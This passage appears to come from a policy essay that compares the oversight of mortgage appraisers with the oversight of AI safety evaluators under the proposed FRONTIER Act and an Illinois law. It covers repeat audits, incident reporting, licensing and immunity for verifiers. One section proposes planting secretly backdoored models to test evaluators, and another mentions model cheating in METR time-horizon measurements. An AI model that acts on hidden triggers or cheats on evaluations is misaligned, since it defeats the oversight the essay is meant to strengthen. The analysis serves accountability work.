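### How pooled records expose an appraiser

Checking whether an evaluator was right takes more than publishing what they wrote. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can check appraisers partly because they collect many lenders' reports in the Uniform Collateral Data Portal. According to Fannie Mae's *UCDP Submission Summary Report Messaging Updates Supporting the Transition to UAD 3.6*, all new reports had to use a new standard format from 2 November 2026, though Fannie Mae offered a temporary exception to lenders that weren't ready.

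With every report in the same format, a computer can compare the floor area in one appraisal with another appraiser's figure for the same house. It can also look for nearby sales that other appraisers used but this appraiser left out, or compare the appraised value with a model's estimate. Shui and Murthy used some of these checks in their study of appraisal management companies.

Pooling also helps lenders spot a pattern sooner. Suppose 30% of appraisals normally match the contract price, and one appraiser matches it 60% of the time. A lender that has ordered ten appraisals from him sees six matches. An appraiser with a true rate of 30% would produce six or more about 5% of the time, so among thousands of honest appraisers, hundreds would look just as suspicious. If ten lenders pool their records and find 60 matches in 100 appraisals, the chance of an appraiser with a true rate of 30% producing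 that many is less than one in a billion.

A pattern like this is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove capture. An appraiser who mostly values new houses on one estate, where identical homes sell at the same list price, may often match that price honestly, so a reviewer still has to look at the individual reports. Fannie Mae's *Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review of Appraisers and Appraisals* (2019) told lenders to use desk reviews, in which the reviewer works from documents, and field reviews, in which the reviewer goes to the property. It also recommended using public records and computer valuations to find errors. A lender that hires a management company still has this duty, because Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* holds the lender responsible for the appraisal.

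AI evaluators could submit their results to a common register in a standard format. A regulator might then notice that one evaluator kept placing models just below the threshold for extra safeguards. But this would be a weak test for now, because outside evaluations are few and cover different models and questions. A regulator would therefore have to check individual evaluations directly.

### Checking AI evaluations without sale prices

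#### Repeated tests

A second evaluator could repeat part of the first one's work, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. It would need the same model version, access, computing power and scoring rules. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended so heavily on how METR counted cheating that two honest evaluators could easily have reported very different numbers.

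No one can repeat an evaluation if the developer has deactivated the model, as OpenAI had with the main model in the Hugging Face attack. The FRONTIER Act would make developers and verifiers keep each report and its supporting materials for five years, but it doesn't clearly require them to keep the model itself. Storing a model costs little compared with training it, so regulators could reasonably require developers to keep a copy.

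Two evaluators can agree and both be wrong, because they will make the same mistake if they use the same flawed test. A repeat evaluation mainly catches an evaluator that skipped work or reported something other than what it found.

The under secretary could order such repeats under the bill's power to require extra assessments. The same power would cover checks on whether a developer had made its promised fixes, and new assessments after a serious incident or a major change to a model. But the bill sets no minimum number of repeats. If the under secretary ordered them only when a report looked suspicious, a verifier that wrote a convincing but softened report would face little risk of a repeat assessment.

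Random selection would be a better deterrent. Suppose five developers each receive two reports a year, and the under secretary repeats two of the ten at random, the same 20% share as in Gujarat. If a verifier softened three of the ten reports, there would be about a 53% chance (1 − 7/10 × 6/9) that at least one of those three would be repeated.

The office might not have the means to do this. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill creates the under secretary's position in a single line of its definitions and authorises no money or special hiring powers for it. An earlier draft had authorised $100 million a year for an existing government testing centre. The new office would have to write most of its rules within 180 days while hiring staff. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, supports the bill and argues that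 Congress should also fund the testing centre heavily. HUD's record with FHA appraisals suggests how much this matters, since HUD could punish bad appraisers but often didn't.

#### Planted faults

A regulator could also plant faults and see whether the evaluator reports them. It might give the evaluator a copy of a model that engineers have secretly trained to misbehave in certain situations. For a compliance audit, it might add records of a fictional model release that lacks a required approval.

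Suppose, for illustration, that a careful evaluator finds 80% of such faults, a careless one finds 30%, and the regulator plants ten. With a pass mark of six, about 3% of careful evaluators would fail and about 5% of careless ones would pass. The regulator could therefore usually tell the two groups apart without waiting for a disaster.

Planting faults in a model or its records would be a worse test of capture than of skill. A captured evaluator may be able to find a problem but unwilling to report it when a client objects. If it guesses that a fault was planted, it can report that fault without upsetting anyone and still soften the real findings. The developer would need to help prepare the altered model or records, so it might warn the evaluator. Only a few of the developer's employees should know about the test, and the regulator should choose the faults. The faults would have to resemble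 real ones closely, which takes skill and money.

#### Later incidents

Economists learned how inflated appraisals were by looking at what later happened to the houses and loans. Incidents involving AI models could be used to check safety evaluations in a similar way if evaluators had to state in advance what they expected.

Both laws would produce some of the necessary records by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents to the government within 72 hours. In the engrossed Illinois text, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill, would count any loss of control, so it would bring in more cases to learn from, including near misses. Members of the public could report incidents too. The yearly reports to Congress would contain only anonymised totals, so the under secretary could privately match an incident to the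 verifier that had missed the danger, but outsiders couldn't.

Regulators can't rely on the worst incidents to reveal which evaluators are too lenient, because those incidents would be too rare. Suppose one evaluator puts a developer's yearly chance of a serious accident at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 5 in 1,000. With ten developers, the first estimate implies one accident every 100 years on average, and the second implies one every 20. Regulators could instead ask for forecasts of smaller, more frequent events, such as how many ways around a model's safeguards outsiders will find in the next six months. An evaluator that was always too optimistic about these events would deserve a closer look, although it might still be right about catastrophes.

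### Complaints, licences and referrals

Reports from an evaluator's employees may be the quickest way to learn about pressure. Appraisers never got the independent complaint line that the Code promised. The Illinois act requires large developers to let employees report anonymously, and to send monthly updates to the employee who complained and quarterly summaries to directors. Employees responsible for managing serious risks can also call the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But these channels are for the developer's employees, so they don't cover an auditor under pressure, who works for someone else.

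The FRONTIER Act does less for individuals. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises it for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. A verification organisation could refer a developer to the US attorney general, but a junior tester who knew that the organisation itself had softened a report would have no obvious place to complain. A complaint line run by the under secretary, open to evaluators' staff and with protection against retaliation, would fill this gap at little cost.

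The main punishment for the verifier would be losing its licence. The under secretary would have to revoke it on finding, for example, that the verifier was no longer independent, had seriously departed from its approved plan or used outdated methods. Illinois's audit clauses require auditors to be competent but not licensed, so the state has no licence to revoke.

A verifier could also lose its licence if models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report weaknesses in writing, because a verifier that stays silent to please a client takes on a risk it could have left with the client.

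The exception could also encourage too much caution. The clause doesn't penalise false alarms, so a nervous verifier might list every conceivable weakness to protect itself, and readers might stop paying attention. Some appraisers and lenders may have become similarly overcautious after the Code took effect.

It would also be hard to prove that a verifier had failed. Under the bill, risk mitigation is acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A lenient verifier could justify a favourable conclusion by assuming very large benefits, much as an appraiser can choose high-priced comparable sales. And if only two or three organisations held licences, an under secretary might hesitate to revoke one, since developers would still need someone to assess them. Suspending a verifier from one type of work might be a more credible threat.

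Mandatory referral is another protection that appraisal rules already use. If an appraiser won't correct a material deficiency, Fannie Mae requires the lender to send the report to the state licensing board. The FRONTIER Act would require a verifier to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours of concluding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

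A duty to refer violations protects an evaluator better than a choice does. A verifier that chooses to report its client might never work for that client again, but one that has to report can say that any competitor would have done the same. Under the bill, a verifier "may" refer less urgent violations but doesn't have to, which leaves it exposed to the client's anger if it does. The bill also doesn't require anyone to refer a verifier suspected of softening a report. Lenders have some reason to report a bad appraiser, because they may have to buy back the loan, but a developer has no such reason to report a lenient verifier. That duty should therefore fall on whichever organisation repeats the assessment.

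### Immunity for verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed. A claimant could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and only if the verifier's willful misconduct had caused it. The claimant would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and couldn't demand the verifier's internal documents until the court had ruled on any motion to dismiss. A verifier that had followed the bill and all relevant government guidance would be protected.

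The exception doesn't cover financial losses. Suppose a verifier knowingly hides a weakness that lets an AI model carry out a cyberattack, and the attack costs companies $2 billion but injures nobody. The companies couldn't recover anything from the verifier. The bill forbids verifiers to make material misrepresentations, but its verification section sets fines only for developers. The verifier could still lose its licence, and general laws against lying to the government might apply.

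There is a good argument for some immunity. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An evaluator with $10 million in yearly revenue couldn't pay a claim of that size and might not find an insurer to cover it. After any disaster, lawyers would be tempted to sue the evaluator along with the developer, even if the evaluator's work had been sound. Some of the few qualified organisations might refuse to do evaluations, and others might fill their reports with caveats. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the earlier June 2026 draft also shielded verifiers.

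But immunity also removes the penalty for carelessness. People harmed by a superficial evaluation couldn't sue the organisation that did it, as long as it had acted in good faith. Insurers would check evaluators' methods if they had to cover their liability, but immunity would remove their reason to do so. Lawsuits also bring out evidence, as New York's case against eAppraiseIT did.

Immunity may affect capture less than either side would expect. In the earlier example, an evaluator stood to lose $3 million by refusing to soften a finding and $1.5 million by softening it. Suppose that without immunity a court could take another $30 million from it, and that there is a 1% chance that the softened finding leads to a disaster and a successful claim. That adds $300,000 to the expected cost of softening, for a total of $1.8 million, so the evaluator would still lose less by giving in. (These figures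 are illustrative.) Catastrophes are too rare, and evaluators too small, for lawsuits to be much of a deterrent. Raising the chance of losing the licence from 5% to 11% would deter evaluators more.

Immunity for honest mistakes is therefore a reasonable way to attract evaluators. Immunity is harder to defend when a verifier deliberately misleads the public and causes only financial losses. Congress could let victims sue in those cases, with damages capped at an amount an evaluator could insure against, and honest verifiers would lose little.

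### Who could refuse an unsound evaluation

Fannie Mae doesn't approve appraisers in advance, but it can tell a lender that it no longer accepts a particular appraiser's work. After that, the lender may not sell Fannie Mae any loans on homes the appraiser valued. This power and the threat to return loans let a purchaser enforce standards without waiting for a licensing board or a court.

No company buys most of the output of AI developers the way Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages. An organisation could play the same role only if developers would struggle to do without it and it had its own reasons to care whether evaluations were accurate.

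Cloud providers have the most direct power, because they could refuse to host a model that hasn't had a sound evaluation. A developer that doesn't own enough data centres must rent computing power to train its models and serve customers, and only a few companies can supply it on that scale. But Microsoft, Google and Amazon all develop models themselves and have invested in other developers, so they gain when a model goes on sale. They are more like a lender that owns an appraisal management company than a mortgage purchaser that will bear the loss.

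Insurers would bear some of the loss. They could refuse to cover a developer whose evaluator lacked access or depended on the developer for income. That would matter little to a rich developer that could do without insurance, unless the law or its customers required cover.

Governments are better placed than either. They are large customers, they pay for much of the response to a disaster, and they can set conditions for what they buy without passing a general law. An agency could refuse to buy any model whose evaluator hadn't received the records it asked for. If several governments used the same conditions, a developer that failed them would lose contracts with all of those governments. But an agency that badly wants the most capable model may waive its own rule, and a developer with hundreds of millions of private users may not need government contracts.

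Large private buyers could add to the pressure. Fannie Mae has already started to set conditions for AI in the mortgage business. In April 2026, it gave lenders a framework for governing their use of AI, according to its list of policy changes. The framework covers how lenders and loan servicers use AI, and a buyer could go further by asking how the developer had its model evaluated. DLA Piper says it is not yet clear whether the published Illinois audits will affect companies that build products on the audited models.

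Buyers could also copy the rule that made lenders buy back bad loans. A contract might have the developer promise that its evaluator had full access and that nobody pressed the evaluator to change a conclusion. If either promise proved false, the buyer could cancel and recover a year's fees. With 50 customers each paying $10 million a year, a developer that broke the promise would owe $500 million, far more than the $3 million that Illinois can fine it for a repeat violation. Customers would first have to find out that the promise had been broken, so they would also need the right to see the log of comments and the evaluator's account of what it could not examine.
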